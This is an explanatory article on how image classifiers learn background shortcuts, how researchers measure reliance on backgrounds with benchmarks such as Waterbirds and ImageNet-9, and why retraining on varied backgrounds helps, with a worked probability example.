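# Retraining an image classifier on varied backgrounds to remove background shortcuts, and checking the result with attribution maps

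## What is a background shortcut, and how does a classifier come to use one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". A modern classifier learns its rule for choosing labels from pictures whose labels are already known, rather than using a rule written by an engineer. Training adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network solely to make the network's labels match the known ones. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, a rule that detects grass matches the labels almost as well as a rule that detects cows, so training can produce either rule.

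The grass rule is a background shortcut because it predicts the label from the background, which appeared together with that label in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach, and one that found a "herd of grazing sheep" in a green hillside with no animal on it. One remedy is to retrain the classifier on pictures in which every class appears against the same range of backgrounds and lighting. Researchers can then check whether the classifier now relies on the object by using attribution maps, which score each pixel or region of an image by its estimated contribution to one output of the model.

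The foreground of an image is the set of pixels showing the object that the classifier should recognise. The background is every other pixel, such as those showing sky, snow, forest or the table under a cup. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes this split with a mask $m$, which holds a 1 for each foreground pixel and a 0 for each background pixel. Multiplying the image $x$ by the mask, pixel by pixel, leaves the foreground, $x \odot m$, and multiplying it by $1-m$ leaves the background.

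Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the network $f$ with the smallest average error on the $n$ training images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The formula has no term for which part of the image the answer came from, so it doesn't distinguish features that make the object what it is from features that merely accompany it. When an accompanying feature predicts the label in the training data, the correlation is spurious. For example, grass may predict the label "cow" in the training images, but it doesn't make an animal a cow, and the correlation fails in images of cows on sand.

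### Waterbirds

Much of the research on background shortcuts uses an artificial dataset, Waterbirds, because its makers controlled how often each type of bird appears with each type of background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, started with bird photographs that had a mask for every bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then used the masks to cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water scenes and 95% of the landbirds were on land scenes, with the remaining 5% of each on the opposite type.

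A group is the set of all images that share one label and one kind of background, so Waterbirds has four groups. The counts below come from Roder and Schweighofer. The last column is for a hypothetical classifier that labels every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird".

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
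| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

This imaginary classifier uses no information about the bird, yet it labels 4,555 of 4,795 images correctly. Average accuracy hides the failure because it weights each group by its size. Getting all 56 waterbirds on land wrong instead of right lowers the average by only 1.2 percentage points. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group. For this classifier, it is 0%.

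Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Their test set has as many birds of each kind on land as on water, which gives enough images to measure the rare groups, so they weighted the average to match the training proportions. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, not far from the imaginary classifier's 95.0% and 0%.

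Longer training improved accuracy on the worst group, but the fully trained network still misclassified four in ten of that group's test images. It labelled every training image correctly, including the exceptions, so it had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

The gap has persisted since 2019, although its size depends on how the model is trained. Roder and Schweighofer repeated ordinary training in 2026 with the same kind of network and got 74.9% accuracy in the worst group and 93.6% overall. They also tested three large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images to text, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images and was instructed to ignore the background. These results are harder to interpret because overall accuracy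 was also poor for CLIP (60.0%) and SAM 3 (64.1%), so some of the errors may come from the category "landbird" rather than the background.

### Why the background wins

Predictive power alone cannot explain these results. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the label in 95% of images and the bird matches it in all of them, so a procedure that selected features only by reliability would choose the bird.

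A classifier may use the background partly because it usually covers more of the picture than the object does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) tested whether area alone matters. The experiment placed a circle and a square at random positions in each image, made both predictive of the label, and varied how many pixels each one covered. When the two shapes predicted the label equally well, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the larger one. With the size ratio fixed at four to one, it still relied more on the larger shape when that shape was the less reliable of the two. The paper suggests this may be why networks use backgrounds instead of smaller objects. That seems plausible, though images of a circle and a square are much simpler than a photograph of a gull in front of a lake.

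The other part of the explanation is simplicity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. If one class has low values and the other has high values, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands of values, it needs four.

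They then built images that each joined an easy feature, a handwritten digit, to a hard one, a small colour photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half the networks used, the researchers swapped the photographs at random between images, so that the photographs no longer matched the labels. The networks' outputs barely changed. When the researchers swapped the digits instead, the networks could no longer tell the classes apart. Yet a network that saw only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy.

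The digit was also the better predictor, at 100% against 95.4%, so its simplicity may not have been the only reason the network used it. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained small networks on purely numerical data in which one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy on new data. The same networks reached 100% when the data didn't include the simple feature. The proportions are similar in Waterbirds, where the scene matches the label 95% of the time and the bird always does.

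Shah and colleagues conjecture that this carries over to photographs. Their argument also assumes that spurious features such as backgrounds are simple, and they did not measure whether a real forest is simpler than a real bird. Evidence about timing is consistent with the conjecture, however. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that a network's response to the spurious feature settles much faster than its response to the feature that matters, and proves for a simplified model that this happens early in training whenever the spurious feature is easy enough. This would explain why the ResNet-50 behaved almost like a pure detector of water and forest after one pass through Waterbirds.

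A preference for simple rules can help a network as well as hurt it, depending on which feature is easier to learn. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews a large body of work that attributes networks' ability to do well on new images at all to this preference. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a small experiment with handwritten digits and a pixel that gave away the answer. It compared the standard training algorithm, which has the stronger simplicity bias, with a newer one called Muon, which learns several features at once. The standard algorithm did better when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets networks to use the harder feature, the photograph, in the digit-and-photograph images.

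The amount of training data also affects which rule a classifier learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the description includes both the rule and the labels it fails to explain. If we apply this to Waterbirds, the background rule is short but leaves 240 exceptions that lengthen the description, while the bird rule is longer but leaves none. As the dataset grows, so does the number of exceptions, but the bird rule stays the same length, so at some size it gives the shorter total description. Marty and colleagues predicted this kind of switch from simple to complex features and found that networks followed it on a partly synthetic benchmark.

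By the same reasoning, more data will not help if the new images contain no exceptions. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that simply enlarging a dataset does not remove shortcuts.

### Why an ordinary test does not reveal the shortcut

The standard way to check a classifier is to set aside some of the collected images at random, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out images. This can reveal that a network has only memorised its training images, but not that it uses a background shortcut, because the held-out images come from the same source and so have the same link between background and label. In a random sample of the Waterbirds training images, about 95% of the birds would again be in their usual surroundings, so the background-only rule would still score about 95%.

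Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work equally well on new pictures that follow the same pattern, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule a network has learned. A simple network trained on the task did very well on them, but did no better than chance when the stars and moons were in other positions, which showed that it had learned position. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the intended rule, although people assume it is.

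Measuring accuracy separately for each group in an ordinary test set requires someone to have thought of the background beforehand and recorded it for each image. It also requires enough images in each group. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set would contain only five or six waterbirds on land, too few for a meaningful accuracy estimate. In many collections the exceptions are missing altogether. Roder and Schweighofer simulated that case by removing both rare groups from the training set. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and a test set without the exceptions would not have revealed the drop. Tests that deliberately break the link between background and class, for instance by swapping backgrounds, can expose the shortcut.

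### A legend and an experiment

The best-known example of a background shortcut is probably fiction. *Detecting Tanks* (Kaufman, 2015) quotes a version in which the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it labelled another 100 photographs without a mistake. The Pentagon then ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the empty ones on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

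The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. In the 1992 version by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In another author's version, the tanks were photographed in the morning and the scene without them after lunch, so the angle of the shadows distinguished the two sets. In other versions, the task is to separate American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones, and the dates range from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. No version can be traced to a report of the work. Kaufman noticed that Hubert Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in one 1992 text but left the word out of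 another from the same year.

The tank story most likely began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier at which someone showed a network that detected tanks. Fredkin pointed out that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. Gwern connects the talk with an Army project by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall in the early 1960s. The project's published results mention no such failure, and earlier work in the same programme describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images. Gwern concludes that the failure probably never happened, and that retellings turned Fredkin's suspicion into a fact.

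Gwern goes further and argues that the legend makes the problem look more common than it is, since people routinely use image networks in new settings with success. The argument has some merit, because Waterbirds is also a constructed case and can't be used to estimate how often shortcuts arise by themselves. But Gwern also lists real cases, including a network that may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them. Another is the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich's account of a project to classify 54 kinds of insects. His assistants photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an attribution map showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

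In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to see whether people would notice, though it is often described as another accident. They picked 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple statistical model on top of features from an early layer of an existing network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

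The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mislabeled a wolf in a scene without snow and a husky in a scene with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with explanations that marked the parts of the image that led to each prediction, and answered the same questions.

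| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than a third of these trained students had trusted a classifier that relied on snow, even though they could see both of the mistakes that revealed this. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample is small. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Being asked again can make people reconsider, but that alone would hardly be enough to raise the count from 12 to 25.

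## How do you measure how much a classifier relies on the background?

The most direct way is to change the background, leave the object alone, and see whether the label changes. If a classifier recognises a gull in front of a lake but not in front of a forest, and the gull's pixels are identical in both pictures, then the background made the difference. With an image $x$, its mask $m$ and a background $b$ from another photograph, the edited picture is

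$$x' = x \odot m + b \odot (1-m)$$

Researchers also hide the object and measure how often the classifier still gets the label right. Alternatively, they add noise to only the object or only the background.

To test whether a classifier trained on whole pictures uses the background, researchers have to keep the trained network as it is and edit only the test images. If they instead train a network only on pictures with the object removed and it still predicts the labels well, this shows that the backgrounds contain information about the label. A network trained on whole pictures may not use that information.

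### ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to build a set of images for both kinds of test. They merged 370 of ImageNet's narrow classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class.

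Some ImageNet images come with a box around the object, but none come with a mask. The researchers used only the images with boxes, which were too few to keep the narrow classes. They used an algorithm called GrabCut to trace the object's outline inside each box. For the test set, they checked the results by hand and discarded images with very bad outlines or much of the old background still attached. They then made seven edited versions of the original set.

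| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Copies of a strip of background in its place | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette in its place | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
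| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in the list |

The versions without an object still contain some information about it. No-FG keeps the object's outline, and a network trained on it reached 70.9% accuracy on test images of the same kind. Even a rectangle in the object's place shows roughly how large the object was. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the background-only images, compared with 11% for guessing.

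### The background gap

The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on Mixed-Same minus its accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both show the same objects on new backgrounds. The background fits the object's class in Mixed-Same but carries no information about the label in Mixed-Rand, so the gap estimates how much accuracy depends on a fitting background.

The measure compares Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same rather than with the untouched photographs because both sets have the same defects from cutting and pasting. These rough edges and slivers of the old background can confuse a classifier whatever the new background shows, but their effect largely cancels out in the subtraction. The figures from Xiao and colleagues for ResNet-50, the network from the Waterbirds experiments, show how much the choice of comparison matters.

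| ResNet-50 trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| ImageNet-9, enlarged about four times | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
| ImageNet-9 | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 points |

The network trained on all of ImageNet scores 19.9 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on the untouched photographs. It scores 13.9 points lower even when the new background comes from the right class, so only the remaining 6.0 points reflect the effect of the background's class. Using the untouched photographs as the baseline would therefore overstate that effect more than threefold.

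The gap may also slightly understate the classifier's reliance on the background. "Bird" covers 52 narrow classes, so a swap within the class can still put a seabird in a forest. Any accuracy lost that way reflects reliance on the background, but it lowers the Mixed-Same score and so shrinks the gap.

### What the 2020 tests found

The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across five networks pretrained on ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 across five trained on the enlarged nine-class set. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why pretraining on ImageNet helped, but left the question open. Training with narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference. Of the methods they tried, only training on random backgrounds reduced the gap more than ImageNet pretraining did.

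Networks trained on images with the object removed correctly classified 42% to 49% of the original photographs, compared with 11% by chance. The backgrounds in ImageNet-9 therefore contain considerable information about the class. Ordinary networks use this information to different degrees, depending on their training. On the Only-BG-T images, networks trained on the enlarged nine-class set scored 42% to 46%, but those pretrained on ImageNet scored 12% to 21%.

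The researchers also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects, though backgrounds this effective were rare. Because the search picks the worst of many backgrounds, the 87.5% measures how vulnerable the network is to deliberately chosen backgrounds and is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene would fool it.

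For about 35% of the test images, the network trained on ImageNet-9 classified the original photograph correctly but got it wrong after the background was randomised. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the background to classify those images. But the same network also loses 12 percentage points of accuracy when the new background comes from an image of the same class, so damage from pasting probably accounts for part of the 35%.

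Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet were better at labelling backgrounds alone, but they depended less on the background, losing less accuracy when it didn't match the object.

Researchers still use these images, often with finer measurements. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image of the same object in the same position to compare a network's responses image by image. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) records the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. This probability also reflects background effects too weak to change whether the answer is correct, which accuracy misses.

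### Some objects depend on their background far more than others

A single average can hide large differences between objects. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut out eight kinds of animals and vehicles and pasted each onto eight kinds of background and onto plain grey. Twenty ImageNet classifiers labelled the images. Their accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 percentage points lower in front of buildings than on grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by more than about 2 points.

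Li used these results to find the hardest pairing, the assignment of one background to each kind of object that lowered the 20 classifiers' accuracy most. He then tested it on 20 other classifiers and on new photographs, since a pairing chosen for its difficulty will look harder than it really is on the images used to choose it. To control for the effect of pasting, he put each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. On the new photographs, six of the 20 were excluded. The remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Most of the difference came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

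These 6.6 points show that some mismatched backgrounds are hard for classifiers in general, including classifiers that weren't used to select them. They are not a background gap, because random pairings already include many unsuitable backgrounds.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

In medical images, researchers can hide the region that a doctor would examine. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. They trained a standard network to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained it separately on five versions of the images: the full X-ray, the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline, the X-ray with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, and two versions that kept only the area inside the outline or inside the rectangle.

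Each network's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For pneumonia, the network trained and tested on X-rays without the rectangle containing the lungs still reached 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60.

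This shows that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis. To see what an ordinary network uses, the researchers tested the network trained on full X-rays with the masked versions. For all five conditions, it did better with the lungs missing than with only the lungs visible. On lungs alone, its results for three conditions were near or below chance.

Some of the evidence outside the lungs is medically legitimate. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart from the heart itself, which remains visible when only the lungs are blacked out, and an effusion can extend beyond the mask. To test what a person could see, Sourget and colleagues gave masked X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience. He found 2 of 35 cases in the images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. The network was therefore probably using something other than visible signs of disease.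 In some full X-rays it used pacemakers, which often accompany an enlarged heart but don't cause it.

Masking can also create a new clue. The study included 1,345 photographs of the eye, in which doctors look for signs of glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. AUC was 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 with the disc removed, which at first looked reassuring. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area for one of the two groups of patients, the disc-only network's AUC could rise to 1.0. Its output depended heavily on the size of the disc, which by itself isn't a sign of glaucoma, and a test that divides the image into relevant and irrelevant regions can't detect a shortcut inside the relevant region.

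### Radar images of military vehicles

The tank detector story has a real, well-documented counterpart in radar. MSTAR is a public set of radar images from the 1990s, showing ten types of military vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks. In the standard test, networks train on images taken at a downward angle of 17° and label images taken at 15°. They now get about 99% right.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every training and test image. This removed the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% by chance. With only the central area visible, it scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone is enough for a high score, though the network can classify most images from the surrounding ground.

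The result is surprising because all the vehicles stood on flat grassland. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it reflects radar. They found that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differed between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images. When they adjusted the ground's brightness to remove these differences, the networks relied less on the ground, although large networks still used its texture. Edward Fredkin likewise suspected that the original tank detector had learned differences in brightness.

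Shaya's 73.3% comes from a network trained on images without vehicles, so it measures the information in the ground. Other experiments tested networks trained on whole images. Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and ground, and calculated how much each region added to the score for the correct type, averaged over every order in which the regions could be revealed. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. In an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, removing the ground reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and hiding the vehicle reduced it to 27%. Part of both drops may have occurred because the network had never seen images edited in these ways.

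A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. This greater variety did not remove the shortcut, since Shaya's network still reached 63.3% accuracy with the vehicle blacked out, against 2.5% by chance, when training and test images came from the same terrains. A control network given only the position of the blacked-out square reached 5.2%, so the position explains little of that accuracy.

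Relying on the background hurt accuracy when the terrain changed. After training on sandstone and bare soil, the network labelled 22.8% of vehicles correctly in factory, urban and woodland scenes, while a network trained and tested on the vehicle alone got 30.8%. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It was 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt when the vehicle was removed, a difference hidden by the ordinary test, where the two models matched on whole MSTAR images.

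### Large pretrained models

CLIP and similar models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, so they may have seen most objects in many surroundings. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP and its relative SigLIP in *Concept Regions Matter*. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. The CLIP and SigLIP models then had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

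The ViT-B/16 version of OpenAI's original CLIP was 24 points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Unlike ImageNet-9, this test has no version with new backgrounds from the same class, so the 24 points include any accuracy lost because the editing damaged the objects, and they can't be compared with a background gap.

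Agarwal and colleagues used attribution maps to sort the errors by cause. They counted an error as background-driven if the evidence for the wrong label lay mainly outside the object. The table lists seven of the 18 models.

| Model (training data) | Accuracy on varied backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 14.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 57.6% | 15.3% |
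| CLIP ViT-bigG (LAION-2B) | 61.6% | 17.8% |
| CLIP ViT-H, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 15.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (WebLI) | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels (WebLI) | 64.9% | 20.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 (WebLI) | 54.8% | 36.0% |

In 17 of the 18 models, confusion between similar categories, such as two species of ape, caused more errors than the background did. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the share of their errors caused by the background wasn't consistently lower. That share roughly doubled in most models when the object was smaller. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely more on whatever covers more of the image. But part of the increase may be an artefact, because even an attribution map spread evenly over the image would fall mostly on the background when the object is small.

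The same analysis gives reason to doubt measurements that use unedited photographs. CounterAnimal, an earlier benchmark, compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the first set and 46.6% of the second, but the background-driven share of errors was about the same in both, at 6.2% and 7.3%. Photographs taken in different places also differ in pose, distance and viewpoint, so a drop in accuracy between them can't be attributed to the background alone.

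*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models were better than linear classifiers at telling images of a class from images that merely contained a misleading cue, and that larger versions did better. *LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) compared image encoders of the same size trained on the same 92 million captioned pictures. The encoder trained with the paper's new method was more robust to background changes than those trained with the CLIP and SigLIP methods.

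For models that answer questions about images, researchers can keep the scene and replace the object. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) asked six such models whether the original object was present after it had been replaced with another, so the correct answer was always no.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% |
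| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% |

These rates don't show whether a model says yes because the scene suggests the missing object, because it tends to say yes to any question, or because it mistakes the new object for the old one. *SpurLens* (2025) gives more direct evidence that scenes matter. The multimodal models it tested recognised objects less well when the things that usually accompany them were missing, and reported absent objects as present when those things appeared. The six models in the table have at most 32 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for larger or newer ones.

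## Why does training on varied backgrounds make a model use the object?

Swapping the backgrounds of training images can remove a shortcut, because a background helps a classifier only when it is more common with one label than with another. Suppose 60% of the wolf photographs in a collection have snow in them, against 6% of the husky photographs. Snow then multiplies the odds of "wolf" by ten. If 30% of each had snow, the snow would leave the odds unchanged.

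Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes this exact. Let $o$ be what the classifier detects on the object and $b$ the background, and assume for now that the two are independent among images with the same label. For two labels $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\frac{P(y_1\mid o,b)}{P(y_2\mid o,b)}=\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_2)}\times\frac{P(o\mid y_1)}{P(o\mid y_2)}\times\frac{P(b\mid y_1)}{P(b\mid y_2)}$$

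The background enters only through the last factor. If every label has the same distribution of backgrounds, that factor is 1 for every background, and the best answer depends on the object alone. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of photographs in which cows and penguins are equally likely to stand on grass or snow. The classifier that makes the best possible use of the frequencies in such data ignores any feature that depends only on the background.

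Learning to ignore the background requires information that ordinary training data lack. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) points out that no algorithm that learns only from the original images and labels can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy after the link between background and label changes. Background replacement adds the missing information through the mask, which marks the pixels that should not affect the label.

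### A worked example with tanks and clouds

In this example, with invented numbers, a collection has as many photographs of tanks as of empty scenes. The sky is cloudy in 95% of the tank photographs and 5% of the empty ones. The classifier can also detect a cue on the object, such as the shape of a gun barrel, which gives the right answer 85% of the time for both labels. Among photographs with the same label, the cue is equally reliable under cloudy and clear skies.

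A cloudy sky is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common with a tank as without one. For the object cue, the ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The natural logarithms of these ratios, 2.94 and 1.73, are the cues' weights. The ideal classifier adds a cue's weight when the cue indicates a tank and subtracts it when the cue indicates no tank. The sky has the larger weight, so the classifier's answer matches the sky cue whenever the two cues disagree. If the object cue indicates a tank but the sky is clear, the total is 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, which corresponds to a tank probability of $1/(1+e^{1.21})$, or about 0.23.

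Now suppose someone replaces the skies so that half the photographs with each label are cloudy. The weight of the sky falls to zero.

| Sky | Object cue | Probability of a tank, original data | Probability of a tank, independent skies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Tank | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Cloudy | Empty | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Clear | Tank | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Clear | Empty | 0.01 | 0.15 |

On the original data, accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, because the sky predicted those photographs' labels better than the object did. On mismatched images (tanks under clear skies and empty scenes under clouds), accuracy rises from 0% to 85%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used. The ten-point loss occurs because the object cue is imperfect. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so an ideal classifier would lose nothing by ignoring the background. This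 reasoning does not cover the losses that researchers have measured in real networks.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, ran a similarly structured experiment. They covered the top of each image of a handwritten digit with red or blue noise and trained networks to tell whether the digit was smaller or larger than 5. The colour usually matched the label in one training set and was independent of it in another. They tested both networks on images where colour was independent of the label. The network trained on matching colours reached 71.7% accuracy overall and 38.0% in the worst group, while the one trained on independent colours reached 88.0% and 83.6%.

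Their method was balancing, which changes the proportions of the existing images by dropping some or giving them different weights. To make label $y$ and background $b$ independent, each image needs the weight

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(b)}{P(y,b)}$$

In the tank example, this ratio is 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, for a tank under clouds and 0.25/0.025 = 10 for a tank under a clear sky. Balancing therefore depends heavily on the few photographs that break the usual pairing of object and background, and it's impossible if there are none. Background replacement reaches the same proportions by making new images, so it can work even without such photographs.

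### Replacing only some of the backgrounds

Someone may replace the skies in only a share $p$ of the photographs, choosing cloudy or clear at random with equal probability. The cloudy share among tanks is then

$$0.95(1-p)+0.5p=0.95-0.45p$$

and among empty scenes it is $0.05+0.45p$. The sky and the object cue have equal weight when the cloudy share among tanks is 85%, which happens at $p=0.10/0.45$, or about 0.22. Beyond that point, the ideal classifier follows the object whenever the two conflict.

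| Share of skies replaced | Cloudy share among tanks | Weight of the sky | Probability of a tank if the cue indicates one under a clear sky | Accuracy on mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 2.94 | 0.23 | 0% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 2.25 | 0.37 | 0% |
| 25% | 83.8% | 1.64 | 0.52 | 85% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 0.68 | 85% |
| 80% | 59.0% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.85 | 85% |

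Accuracy jumps once and then stays the same, but the sky keeps some weight until every sky is random. If a tank is half hidden and the object cue is right only 60% of the time, the cue has a weight of 0.41, and the sky outweighs it until $p$ reaches about 0.78. A classifier could therefore pass a test on clear pictures of tanks and still use the sky when the tank is hard to see.

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) aim to move the training data towards independence between object and background, though not necessarily all the way, because too many edited images may reduce accuracy on natural ones. They also avoid going past independence, because if most tanks in the new training set stood under clear skies, the classifier could learn to use the sky again, this time with clear sky as evidence of a tank.

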